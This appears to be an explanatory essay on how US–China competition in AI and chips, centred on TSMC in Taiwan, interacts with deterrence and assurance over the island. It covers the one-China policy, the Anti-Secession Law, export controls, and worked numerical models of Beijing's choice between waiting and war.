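# Reassuring Beijing over Taiwan while competing with China in AI

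## What connects Taiwan's status with competition over AI?

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of 23.3 million people, across a strait from mainland China. The People's Republic of China claims the island, has never governed it, and reserves the right to take it by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons and does not say whether it would fight to defend the island. The United States is also China's main competitor in artificial intelligence, and one Taiwanese company makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips.

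Some analysts who accept competition with China in AI, or expect it whatever anyone advises, want Washington to pair it with assurance towards Beijing. Assurance (or reassurance) is a promise, in words or acts, that a state which holds back will not suffer for it or lose what it is protecting. Here the promise would be that American competition in AI and chips is not a plan to separate Taiwan from China permanently. States usually combine assurance with deterrence, which means preventing an action by making the other side expect to lose more than it would gain. Both Taiwan specialists and people who write about AI have made these proposals, and each group assumes facts that the other may not know.

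### Taiwan's present position

Taiwan still calls itself the Republic of China because its government came from the mainland after losing a civil war. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, the Republic began on the mainland in 1912 and took Taiwan over from Japan in 1945. In 1949 the Communist Party won the war and founded the People's Republic of China, and the defeated government retreated to Taiwan. The United States continued to recognize that government as the government of China until 1 January 1979, when it switched recognition to Beijing. Since then it has dealt with Taiwan unofficially through the American Institute in Taiwan, a nonprofit corporation whose staff do much of what an embassy would do.

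Under what diplomats call the status quo, Taiwan governs itself without formal independence, and Beijing does not rule it. Taiwan's parties disagree about where this should lead. President Lai Ching-te of the Democratic Progressive Party, in office since May 2024, holds that Taiwan is a sovereign country and warns of annexation. The Kuomintang, which once ruled the mainland, wants to lower tensions through engagement. It remains open to eventual unification with a democratic mainland, though the mainland is not a democracy now. Together with a smaller party, the Kuomintang has controlled the legislature since February 2024. The next presidential election is due in January 2028.

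### One-China principle, one-China policy

The US one-China policy is narrower than Beijing's one-China principle. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. “One-China” Policy and Taiwan* (2025), Beijing's principle holds that there is one China, that Taiwan is an inalienable part of it, and that the People's Republic is the sole legal government of the whole. Washington "recognizes" the People's Republic as "the sole legal Government of China", but it only "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan belongs to that China, meaning that it has noted the claim without endorsing it. Washington takes no position on who holds sovereignty over Taiwan. Beijing maintains that every country with which it has diplomatic relations accepted the principle, and Congress has urged American and European governments to keep pointing out the difference between the principle and their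 own policies.

American officials describe their policy as "guided" by a set of older texts:

- In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, which came out of President Nixon's visit to China, the United States acknowledged that Chinese on both sides of the strait held Taiwan to be part of one China, and did not challenge that view.
- In the Normalization Communiqué of December 1978, the two governments set the terms on which they would open diplomatic relations.
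- In the August 17 Communiqué of 1982, the Reagan administration stated that it intended to reduce arms sales to Taiwan gradually, having in mind Beijing's stated policy of striving for peaceful reunification.
- The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 is the American law under which the United States supplies Taiwan with arms for its self-defence and keeps up its own capacity to resist force or coercion against the island.
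- The Six Assurances are statements that President Reagan had an envoy deliver to Taiwan's president in July 1982 about what Washington had not conceded to Beijing.

The United States gave the Six Assurances to Taipei, not Beijing, so they are not assurance in the sense used above. The Congressional Research Service's *President Reagan’s Six Assurances to Taiwan* (2026) prints three official versions with slightly different wording. In the first, Washington told Taipei that it had not agreed to set a date for ending arms sales, to consult Beijing about them beforehand, to mediate, to revise the Taiwan Relations Act or to take a position on sovereignty, and that it would never press Taiwan to negotiate. Comparing this version with the 1982 communiqué shows why officials argue over single words.

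None of these texts settles whether American forces would defend Taiwan. A treaty once bound the United States to defend the island, but it lapsed at the start of 1980, and Congress put no such promise in the Taiwan Relations Act. The practice of leaving the question open is called strategic ambiguity. It means Beijing has to plan for an American intervention that Taipei cannot count on.

During 2026 President Trump spoke more loosely about Taiwan than his officials did. In a television interview in Beijing in May, he said he was not looking to "travel 9,500 miles to fight a war". He also said he was holding back a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan, which he called "a very good negotiating chip". In June Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress that policy had not changed and that Washington does not consult China on such sales. The US envoy in Beijing also said policy was unchanged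 in September, after Xi Jinping's visit to the White House, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi talks* (2026). When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi proposed cooperation on AI and warned of "great turbulence" over Taiwan in the same conversation. Trump had still not approved the arms package at that point, according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026).

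### When Beijing says it would use force

China's leaders say they prefer to absorb Taiwan peacefully, but Xi has also declared that Beijing "will never promise to renounce the use of force". The *Anti-Secession Law* (2005) sets out the conditions for using force. China's National People's Congress passed it while Taiwan had a president whose moves Beijing considered provocative. Much of the law is mild. It provides for trade and travel, and for talks "on an equal footing" that may proceed in stages, and it offers Taiwan "a high degree of autonomy" after unification. It also declares the matter an internal affair in which no outside force may interfere.

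Article 8 names three situations in which the state is to use "non-peaceful means":

1. "Taiwan independence" forces bring about the fact of Taiwan's secession, under any name or by any means.
2. Major incidents occur that would entail secession.
3. The possibilities for peaceful reunification are "completely exhausted".

China's cabinet and its top military body, the Central Military Commission, decide whether to act, and they report promptly to the legislature's standing committee. In the official English translation, the state "shall" use such means. The Chinese verb, 得, is closer to "may", so the article reads more like permission to act than a requirement.

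The third condition matters most for the proposals on assurance because it requires only a judgement in Beijing that waiting has become pointless, and the law contains no test for that judgement. The first two require an event that looks like secession. A Chinese leadership that believed the United States meant to keep Taiwan separate permanently, by whatever means, would be partway to that judgement even if nobody in Taipei had declared independence.

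Xi has also ordered China's armed forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, according to *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025). The order concerns readiness and sets no date for a war.

### Why AI runs through Taiwan

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that other companies design. Nvidia, Google and Amazon design AI accelerators, which are chips for training and running AI models. Nvidia is the largest of these designers. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's products supplied over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use by late 2025. Nvidia and most of its competitors send their designs to a TSMC factory, or "fab".

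Published figures for TSMC's and Taiwan's shares of advanced chip production measure slightly different things. TSMC makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips of all kinds, including those from its fabs outside Taiwan, according to Klingler-Vidra (2026) in *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* reports that about 90% of the most advanced logic chips are physically made in Taiwan. Production of AI accelerators is even more concentrated. Epoch AI says TSMC makes "nearly all" of them, primarily in Taiwan.

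An AI accelerator needs a logic die, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, all of which have been in short supply since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the calculating. The memory comes from two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American firm, Micron. Packaging joins the die and memory into one working unit, mostly by a TSMC process called CoWoS. It gets less attention than the fabs, but data centres can't use a finished die without it. Epoch AI found that four American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025.

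TSMC has begun to move some of this work abroad. Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing with a length in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer technology. The company's first fab in Arizona has mass-produced 4-nanometre chips since late 2024, and its second should start making 3-nanometre chips in 2027, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. Once all announced fabs are complete, Arizona should hold around 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and below. Focus Taiwan reported in January 2026 that TSMC's first fab in Japan had been in mass production since the end of 2024 and that a second was under construction.

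TSMC lists six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre in its current Arizona plans, and announced further building in July 2026. At a groundbreaking on 4 December 2026, Trump put the total investment at $365 billion. TSMC then explained that the total was still $265 billion and that he had added $100 billion already included in the plan, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026).

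Arizona can therefore make the silicon for a current Nvidia chip, since Nvidia's accelerators have used the 4-nanometre process. But in August 2025 the dies still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, writing that month, thought the United States was unlikely to gain any meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. The Trump administration wants domestic plants to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of its term. Taiwan's government has called moving 40% of chip capacity to the United States "impossible", but the administration could in principle meet its target without that move. On any of these numbers, most of the world's AI chips will come from Taiwan for several more years.

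### What the export controls cover

US and allied export controls restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Biden administration imposed the main controls, with the stated aim of denying China the computing power to train and run the strongest AI models. The rules cover chips from Taiwan because they extend to foreign goods made with American technology. The limits on machines matter as much as those on chips, because Chinese firms that design their own AI chips struggle to make them in quantity without the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. By August 2025 the Trump administration had relaxed some of the restrictions, and smugglers were evading others. Chinese executives, including the head of DeepSeek, one of the country's leading AI developers, said openly that computing power was their constraint.

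American companies depend on chip factories in Taiwan, which Beijing regards as its own, and American rules stop Chinese companies from buying the best chips those factories make. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think this arrangement is dangerous, but they still expect political considerations to count for more than chips in any Chinese decision about the island, which Beijing claimed decades before the AI industry existed.

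### The five proposed measures

Few authors propose all of the following together, and several of the ideas were in circulation before anyone connected Taiwan with AI.

1. Restrained rhetoric: American officials and AI executives would stop describing AI as a race for lasting dominance over China, and officials would stop speaking of Taiwan as a strategic asset to keep out of Chinese hands. Writers on AI press the first half of this and Taiwan specialists the second.
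2. Restated policy: Washington would repeat, consistently and at a high level, that it keeps its one-China policy. This comes from Taiwan specialists, and it concerns Taiwan policy in general. Brookings' *Cross-Strait Crossroads* (2026) contains a recent version, and Harris (2022), in *Deterring a Chinese invasion of Taiwan*, wanted the United States to convince all sides that the status quo is sustainable.
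3. Export controls with off-ramps: the US government would publish conditions which, once China met them, would lead it to ease or lift particular restrictions. This belongs to writers on AI and technology policy.
4. Crisis channels: the two governments and their militaries would agree on lines and meetings through which to talk during an incident at sea or in the air. Specialists on Taiwan and on US-China military relations have wanted these since long before the competition over AI.
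5. Limits on AI in nuclear command: both countries would keep humans in charge of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and would restrict what AI may do in the sensors, networks and procedures around that decision. Writers on AI and on nuclear arms control propose this for nuclear crises of every kind, of which one over Taiwan is the case they most often have in mind for these two countries.

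## How can a promise of restraint help prevent a war?

The idea of pairing deterrence with assurance comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling's 1960s work on threats. *The Diplomacy of Violence* distinguishes brute force, which takes or holds something regardless of what the other side wants, from coercion, which influences the other side's choices by threatening pain it can avoid. The target therefore has to know which behaviour will bring the pain on and which will prevent it. Schelling wrote that certain death may stun a man, "but it gives him no choice".

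Deterrence is a form of coercion, and it requires a promise as well as a threat. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling explained that "One more step and I shoot" stops a man only if he also believes "And if you stop I won't." If he expects to be shot either way, he has no reason to stop. The promise usually goes unsaid, and Schelling thought this was why Western governments, which relied mostly on deterrence, tended to forget it. Forgetting it could start a war, because an enemy who thinks he is about to be attacked anyway has more reason to do what the threat was meant to deter, and to do it sooner.

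A promise of this kind becomes more credible over time, because the gunman keeps it every minute that he holds his fire while the other man stands still. Schelling contrasted this with compellence, his word for threats meant to make someone act. If the gunman orders the man to move back a mile, the man has to wonder whether the gunman will then demand a second mile, and nothing has happened yet that could settle his doubt.

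### The security dilemma

States can also frighten each other without making any threat, because steps one side takes for defence look to the other like preparation for attack. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) gives the standard account of this problem, known as the security dilemma. A householder can bar the windows without alarming the neighbours, but many measures that make one state safer make others less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, and any navy that could do so could also raid another country's coast or cut off its colonies.

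Leaders make the dilemma worse when they assume everyone can see their intentions. During Senate hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation which felt the treaty was aimed at it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". By that reasoning, any Soviet objection would be evidence of guilt. Jervis recommended that a state seeking cooperation show its rival that it will not exploit the rival's restraint. Nikita Khrushchev tried to do this in the Cuban missile crisis. While offering to withdraw his missiles, he told President Kennedy that the Soviets knew they could not win by attacking the United States, so Kennedy had no reason to strike first.

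### The argument about Taiwan

Three American specialists on China brought these ideas together in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, about six weeks before Taiwan elected Lai president. Glaser, Weiss and Christensen (2023), in *Taiwan and the True Sources of Deterrence*, wrote about Taiwan policy in general and did not discuss AI or chips. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A state that expects something unbearable if it does not fight has little reason to avoid war, even a costly one.
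2. A threat therefore deters only if it is conditional. The target must believe that attacking will bring the harm on and that holding back will spare it.
3. Military power makes a state's threats easier to believe and its assurances harder to believe.
4. Beijing would find it unbearable to lose the chance of unification for good, or to see something like the old American alliance with Taiwan return.
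5. Washington, Taipei and Beijing have all concentrated on showing resolve and have neglected their assurances to one another.
6. Stronger American and Taiwanese defences, which all three writers want, may therefore fail to prevent a war unless clearer assurances go with them.

They support the claim about neglect with examples. President Biden incorrectly said in 2021 that the United States had a treaty commitment to defend Taiwan, and later said that Taiwan "is independent". His officials stopped saying that Washington would accept any settlement the two sides reached peacefully. A senior Pentagon official called Taiwan a "critical node" in the island chain off China's coast, which implied that no form of unification would be acceptable. Beijing had offered in 1993 to let a unified Taiwan run its own political, military and financial affairs and to station no troops or officials there,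 but by 2022 its policy papers had dropped both offers.

These cases show what each government said, but the evidence for how Beijing understood the American statements is weaker. It is mainly public complaints, such as the foreign minister's charge in August 2022 that Washington was using Taiwan to contain China, and Chinese officials would have reason to complain whether or not they were afraid.

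Glaser and colleagues ask something of each government:

- Washington would explain its one-China policy in a major speech and say that it will accept any peaceful outcome that has the assent of Taiwan's people. Officials would stop calling Taiwan a country, an ally or a strategic asset, and would object when Taipei moves towards formal independence. The Speaker of the House would not visit.
- Beijing would reduce its military operations near Taiwan and go back to respecting the centreline of the strait, which its forces had tacitly observed for two decades. It would also rewrite the Anti-Secession Law to promise that it will not use force as long as Taiwan does not pursue formal independence.
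- Taipei would hold no referendum on changing its official name and would not formally give up its claim to the mainland. Lai's party would consider suspending the clause in its 1991 charter that calls for a "Republic of Taiwan".

In their view, an assurance is a necessary part of a threat, not a reward for good behaviour. Washington could therefore give one without getting anything in return, provided that this did not weaken the American ability to respond. They would keep that ability, whereas the Quincy Institute's *Beyond Strategic Ambiguity* proposes ruling out direct American intervention.

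Beijing may have less interest in offering reassurance of its own. Eikenberry (2025), in *Military Aspects of Deterrence and Reassurance Regarding Cross-Taiwan Strait Conflict*, observes that the military balance has shifted far in China's favour since the 1990s. If a Chinese leader proposed fewer exercises around Taiwan, hawks in the armed forces could answer that China has no need to reassure anybody because American and Taiwanese deterrence is weakening anyway.

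### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how arms and assurances interact. Suppose Beijing values the status quo at 0, the permanent separation of Taiwan at −100 and a war over the island at −60. Let *q* be the probability, in Beijing's own estimate, that Taiwan will separate permanently if China waits. The expected value of waiting is then

*q* × (−100) + (1 − *q*) × 0 = −100*q*

and the value of attacking is −60. Beijing does better to attack when −100*q* is lower than −60, which happens once *q* exceeds 0.6. More generally, the threshold is the cost of war divided by the cost of separation.

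Now suppose the United States sends Taiwan arms that would make a war worse for China, at −70. The threshold rises to 0.7. If Beijing's estimate of *q* stays at 0.5, the arms make an attack less likely. But Beijing may take them as a sign that Washington supports independence, and raise its estimate to 0.75. Waiting is then worth −75, which is worse than war, so the arms provoke an attack.

| Situation | Value of war | *q* | Value of waiting | Beijing's better choice |
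|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the arms arrive | −60 | 0.5 | −50 | Wait |
| Arms, and Beijing's expectations do not change | −70 | 0.5 | −50 | Wait, by a wider margin |
| Arms that Beijing reads as support for independence | −70 | 0.75 | −75 | Attack |
| The same arms, with assurances that lower *q* to 0.6 | −70 | 0.6 | −60 | Wait |

In the last row Beijing prefers waiting by 10 points, the same margin as before the arms arrived. So these arms make Taiwan safer only if they raise *q* by less than 0.1. Washington could try to offset a larger rise with more arms. But as *q* approaches 1, Beijing is in the position of Schelling's man who expects a bullet whether or not he stops, and the arms would have to make war almost as bad for Beijing as losing Taiwan.

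The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Deterrence and Dissuasion in the Taiwan Strait* (2023) describes how the rise in *q* could happen. Acts meant to show American resolve can strengthen Beijing's suspicion that the real US policy is to separate Taiwan from China permanently. The institute still favors making any war as damaging to China as possible.

The example depends on Beijing considering separation worse than war. If it considered war worse, the threshold would be above 1, fear of separation could never cause an attack, and the assurances would be unnecessary. The Quincy Institute's *Deterrence in the Absence of Reassurance is a Dangerous Game* defends this ranking, arguing that China could recover from a first defeat and try again, whereas the permanent loss of Taiwan would almost certainly bring down the country's senior leaders and might destabilise the whole regime. Nobody has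 been able to test this judgement about Chinese politics, and a failed invasion might also bring down those leaders.

At least one government has accepted a terrible war for the sake of national unity. According to Jervis, in *Deterrence and Perception*, American officials in the 1960s worked hard to make their threats against North Vietnam believable, but they underestimated how much the North valued reunification. It was willing to fight the war they were threatening.

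Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is the usual historical case of a state that fought because waiting looked ruinous. The Taipei Times (2023) quotes the analyst Michael Mazarr, who says that potential aggressors sometimes act "because they believe they face national ruin otherwise", and that Japan's leaders knew they had little chance of winning. Jervis says instead that many of those leaders expected the Americans to fight a limited war and then settle. If Mazarr is right, Japan had a high *q* in the terms of the earlier example, and an assurance might have helped. Jervis's explanation implies that Japan underestimated the damage a war would do, which called for a clearer threat.

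The example also leaves out a good deal:

- It gives war a single value, although that figure has to average over victory, defeat and everything between them. A Chinese leader confident of winning quickly would put it much higher than −60.
- It offers Beijing only two options. In practice China could blockade Taiwan, or wear down its position in steps too small to provoke a response. Schelling called this "salami tactics" and pointed out that a blockade leaves the other side to make the next move.
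- Beijing decides once, when in reality it can wait a year and look again. Eikenberry notes that this could work either way. Leaders who expect China to keep gaining strength can afford patience, but leaders who think its power has peaked may see a window closing. A shifting balance also makes it harder to believe a promise about the future, which is the commitment problem.
- Washington does not control *q*. Taiwan's voters and politicians affect it too, and so does whatever Chinese leaders choose to believe about them.

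### If Beijing wants to change the status quo

The example also assumes that Beijing can live with the status quo, which it values at 0. The argument's main critics, Kuo, Hunzeker and Christopher (2024), reject that assumption in *Scared Strait*. They accept that deterrence needs assurances as well as threats, and that the United States and China may be caught in a security dilemma, but they deny that China and Taiwan are in one. A security dilemma arises between states that want to defend what they have, and China wants to take political control of Taiwan. They argue that reassuring a government with that aim will only embolden it.

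These critics also argue that the United States already tried engagement for decades, starting in the 1990s, and that it produced a stronger and more aggressive China. They object to treating an American official's slip of the tongue as comparable to a rehearsed blockade. They think China should be the one to offer assurances because it is the party most able to break its commitments. In the meantime, they want more military coordination with Taiwan and a clearer American demand for a peaceful resolution.

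*Foreign Affairs* printed the letter with a response from Glaser, Weiss and Christensen, under the title *How Should America Deter China From Attacking Taiwan?* (2024). They deny that they put assurance first or offer concessions, and point out that their essay began with the growing threat from Beijing. They argue that threats always need assurances, even when the target is a state that threatens to change the status quo by force, because such states "can attack out of fear" too. The United States never has to assure Canada, since it has no reason to threaten it. They add that Japan, the Philippines and South Korea are less likely to give American forces the access they need if Washington or Taipei appears to be causing the trouble. They also complain that their critics do not say how policy should change, which is unfair, as the letter names several changes.

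Part of this disagreement is over what counts as a security dilemma. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* summarises Jervis's theory as one about states with "fundamentally compatible goals", and the ultimate goals of Beijing and Taipei are not compatible. But Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, used a looser test. He wrote that few states are completely satisfied, and that the test is whether both sides prefer the status quo to the sacrifices and risks of trying to expand. A China that wants Taiwan but would rather accept the status quo than fight a war for it could pass. Schelling's point about the gunman does not require a security dilemma, since it applies just as well when the man walking towards the gun is a robber.

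How much Beijing dislikes the status quo matters more. Suppose Beijing values the status quo at −40 instead of 0, with war back at −60. Waiting is now worth −40 − 60*q*, so Beijing does better to attack once *q* exceeds one third. Arms that worsen war to −70 raise that threshold to one half. Both tools still work, but there is much less room for error. If Beijing values the status quo at less than −60, it does better to attack even when it sees no risk of separation, and only making war worse for Beijing can deter it.

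A separate charge is that assurance emboldens Beijing. If China values the status quo at 0, as before, and an American promise lowers *q* from 0.75 to 0.5, waiting is worth −50. But if the promise also convinces Beijing that the United States would stay out of the fight, the value of war might rise from −70 to −45, and Beijing would attack. This is why Glaser and colleagues require that an assurance not weaken the threat. Whether Washington can meet that condition depends on how Beijing interprets its words, which neither side in the debate can show.

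The Asan Forum's *Deterrence, Assurance and China's Agency in its Taiwan Policy*, a commentary by the China scholar Steve Tsang, distinguishes two ways a war could start. In the first, Taipei formally declares independence and Beijing reacts. Tsang thinks the advice of Glaser, Weiss and Christensen works well in that case. In the second, nobody provokes China, and Xi seizes Taiwan because he regards it as part of the "China Dream", his programme of national rejuvenation, which he means to complete by 2049. Assurance does much less to stop a leader pursuing such a mission. Tsang adds that Xi has made it dangerous for generals to advise against a course he favours, so Xi must be able to see and understand a deterrent for himself.

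Tsang would therefore threaten economic ruin so severe that it could cost Xi his hold on power. As evidence that this would work, he points out that Xi suddenly abandoned the zero-Covid policy in late 2022, after protesters began to challenge his authority. That is a single case, and the threat came from Chinese citizens, which Xi may fear more than a threat from foreign governments. But Tsang also wants Washington to assure Xi that it is not promoting Taiwan's statehood or trying to sabotage his programme, so that Xi can postpone his goal without giving it up.

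Observers cannot easily tell whether China is acting from hope of gain or fear of loss, because, as Jervis pointed out, either motive can produce the same hostile act. He thought historians would need the archives to settle that question even for the Cold War. He also described a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would settle for safety but cannot get it, because power or technology is shifting in ways that no promise can reverse. Conciliating a state in that position can be as fruitless as appeasing an aggressor. Mistakes in either direction have done great harm. Jervis's examples include British policy in the 1930s, which treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances.

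### What makes a promise believable

If the United States planned to separate Taiwan from China, it would have every reason to deny the plan, so Beijing learns little from a denial. A costly signal is more informative because it is an act that a state with hostile intentions would lose too much by imitating.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways of making a signal costly. Leaders tie their hands when they make a public commitment that an audience at home will punish them for breaking. They sink costs when they spend money at the outset that they cannot recover, for example by mobilising troops. Slantchev argues that military moves do both, because mobilisation is expensive and makes backing down harder.

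Both methods suit threats better than promises of restraint. If a president publicly promises to accept any peaceful settlement that Taiwan's people approve, the promise binds the president only if Americans would punish a president who broke it. Voters and members of Congress might well punish a president for abandoning Taiwan, but it is hard to imagine them punishing one for being too friendly to it. Spending money on ships and troops shows that Washington cares about Taiwan, and Glaser and colleagues say that Beijing has long expected an American intervention anyway.

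To signal restraint, a state usually has to give up an advantage that it could have used. According to Jervis, some American analysts in the late 1950s and early 1960s thought that both the United States and the Soviet Union would be safer if the Soviets protected their missiles against attack. Helping or encouraging them to do so would have been a costly signal in the strict sense. It would have reduced American power to coerce the Soviet Union, and a United States planning a surprise attack would have wanted the missiles exposed.

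By this standard, much of what Glaser, Weiss and Christensen ask for would be a weak signal. A speech requires little sacrifice, and they describe suspending the party's independence clause as nonbinding and reversible, although it could lose Lai some support among his own followers. Fewer Chinese exercises would be a stronger signal, because China would lose both training and a means of pressure. In the experiments in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek found that high costs made signals more credible however the sender incurred them. One type, "reducible" costs, worked even when low. The sender bears these at the start but may partly recover them later.

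Words can still carry information. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, modelled crises in which a threatened state can arm, look for allies or strike first, as well as back down or stand firm. Since hostile talk can provoke these reactions, a government has some reason to be careful with it, and its rivals can learn something from what it chooses to say. If this is right, American officials could raise *q* with a few speeches, without selling Taiwan any weapons.

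## Why might Beijing read AI competition as a plan for Taiwan, and would calmer language help?

Most of what American officials and AI executives say about competing with China never mentions Taiwan. If their words make Beijing think the island is more likely to separate permanently, Chinese leaders must be making the connection themselves. They could infer it from talk of a permanent American lead or of destroying TSMC's factories, from descriptions of Taiwan as an asset to keep out of Chinese hands, from Taiwan's own chip controls, or from the transfer of production to the United States. Chinese officials have openly made the connection in some of these cases, but in others the evidence is mostly American analysts' predictions of how Beijing will think.

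### Talk of a decisive lead

People who write about AI use "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead so large that no rival could overcome it. They usually expect it to come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks, or from superintelligence, which would be far better than people at nearly every task.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains why such a lead would frighten a rival. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta. A state with superintelligence might subdue its opponents without touching their nuclear weapons. At the extreme, it might gain a "strategic monopoly", for example by locating every hidden submarine and mobile missile launcher, so that nuclear deterrence no longer protected anyone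 else. The three oppose an American project with that aim because they think China would not wait for it to succeed. They expect states to sabotage any rival that gets close, through hacking, insiders or, as a last resort, strikes on data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

In their later chapter on economic and military strength, they describe the world's dependence on Taiwan for high-end AI chips as a strategic vulnerability, and report that many analysts put the chance of a Chinese invasion within a decade at 10% or more. An invasion would cut off the West's supply of new AI chips. They argue that China would suffer less, because every year it spends about as much on its own chip industry as the United States committed under its chip subsidy law, the CHIPS Act. China could then gain a decisive lead where the West now has the advantage. They recommend building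 chip factories at home.

That forecast assumes that Chinese chip production would survive a war and the sanctions that followed. It also covers only new chips, and the West would keep those it had already installed. In the chapter, Hendrycks and colleagues treat an invasion as a danger to chip supply, not as something an AI race might provoke. But they include chip factories among the things a state could sabotage to stop a rival, and most of the factories that matter are in Taiwan. A Chinese planner could therefore conclude from the work of three prominent Americans that taking the island might win the race.

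Paul Triolo, an American analyst of Chinese technology policy, does argue that the race could provoke an attack. His essay, The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, dates from the middle of 2025. The argument goes like this:

1. Policymakers in Washington have come to believe that whichever country reaches AGI first will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
2. Neither government will let the other get there without some response.
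3. Nobody will know for certain how close either side is, so each will act on what it believes about the other.
4. American companies train their models on chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.
5. If Beijing came to believe that those companies were nearing AGI, it might take action against Taiwan "that it would not otherwise have considered".

Triolo blames the export controls as well as the rhetoric, and wants the two governments to discuss AGI directly. He cites no Chinese statement to support the last step of the argument, and writes that officials in Beijing know about the American idea of a decisive advantage but have probably not thought through what it implies. He also believes Chinese companies are keeping pace, helped by China's long-term energy planning. Chinese leaders who agreed with him would have little reason to fear a permanent American lead.

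Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe much the same danger, but more tentatively. They think it is debatable whether Xi believes AGI is near, and note that China seems focused on applying AI in fields such as robotics. But American progress, continued chip controls and "escalating rhetoric" could make Chinese leaders reconsider.

The invented numbers from the earlier example can show how this might work. Beijing valued separation at −100 and war at −60, put the chance of separation at 0.5, and waited, because it would attack only above 0.6. Now add a probability *r* that the United States gains a decisive lead in AI, and suppose Beijing thinks Taiwan would then be lost for certain. The total chance of separation becomes

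*r* + (1 − *r*) × 0.5

which passes 0.6 once *r* exceeds 0.2. Suppose Beijing also thinks that a war would set American AI back by cutting off its chips, and counts this as worth 5 points. War is then at −55, the threshold falls to 0.55, and *r* has to exceed only 0.1. Calmer language might lower *r*. It would do nothing about the 5 points, which depend on where the factories are.

Chinese officials publicly respond to talk of an American lead by accusing the United States of containment. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a worldwide slowdown in AI development. He also warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", and asked Washington to keep restricting chip sales. Two days later the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition",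 according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". China's Commerce Ministry rejected American complaints that Chinese developers had copied American models, and accused Washington of trying to monopolize the industry. None of these reported replies mentions Taiwan.

### Chips and the island's status

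Chinese officials do connect chips with Taiwan's status when asked about the island itself. In 2022, after years in which American officials had called Taiwan strategically valuable, China's foreign minister accused Washington of using it to contain China. The Taiwan Affairs Office, which handles Beijing's relations with the island, extended the charge to chips on 2 December 2026. Asked about reports that TSMC might invest $22.6 billion in factories in Texas, the spokeswoman, Zhu Fenglian, said Taiwan's government was willing to be America's pawn in "using Taiwan to contain China" and a cash machine for American manufacturing, according to the state broadcaster's reporters 黄 and 张 (2026), in *国台办：民进党当局持续“跪美卖台”，牺牲台产业利益*.

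Taiwan's own controls have drawn similar replies. In June 2025 its economy ministry confirmed that it had put Huawei and SMIC on its export control list, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan adds Huawei, SMIC to export control list* (2025). Huawei designs China's best-known AI chips and SMIC makes them, and Taiwanese firms now need a licence to supply either. Taiwan listed 601 organisations from several countries in that round, but Zhu called the listing "despicable" and an attempt to curry favour with Washington, according to AFP's *China calls Taiwan's tech blacklist 'despicable'* (2025). She did not call it a step towards independence in those remarks. The following month Beijing put eight Taiwanese organisations on its own export control list and accused them of cooperating with "Taiwan independence" separatists. But the organisations Zhang (2025) names in *8 Taiwan entities added to export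 control list* include an aircraft maker, a shipbuilder and a weapons institute, so the accusation concerned arms more than AI.

A year later an official applied the charge of separatism to AI chips. Bloomberg had reported that Taipei was considering criminalising unauthorised sales of AI chips to the mainland. Asked about this on 17 June 2026, Taiwan Affairs Office spokesman Chen Binhua said that the plan, if real, would be further proof that Taiwan's ruling party was cutting economic ties to "rely on the United States to seek independence". In the same answer, reported in 中国新闻网's *台当局拟严管AI芯片输入大陆 国台办回应* (2026), he invited Taiwanese companies to invest on the mainland.

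Some Americans have talked about destroying TSMC's factories so that China could not have them. In 2021 the scholars Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to wreck the plants if China invaded, which would make the island less worth taking. In May 2023 the American congressman Seth Moulton mentioned, without endorsing it, the idea that the United States could threaten to blow them up, and Taiwan's defence minister replied that his forces would not tolerate it. The threat is meant to deter an invasion, but Beijing could also read it as a sign that Washington would rather see Taiwan ruined than unified with China. The Taiwan Affairs Office did not take up the idea when it commented on TSMC in July, October and December 2026, so those comments give little sign that it worries Beijing much.

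Moving chip production out of Taiwan is harder to interpret. If the United States made its own AI chips, it could fight over Taiwan without losing its AI industry, but it could also abandon the island with less harm to itself. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick are concerned about the transition, because an attack on Taiwan would do less damage to American AI as TSMC's overseas factories grow. A Chinese leadership that wanted to do that damage would therefore have a reason to attack sooner.

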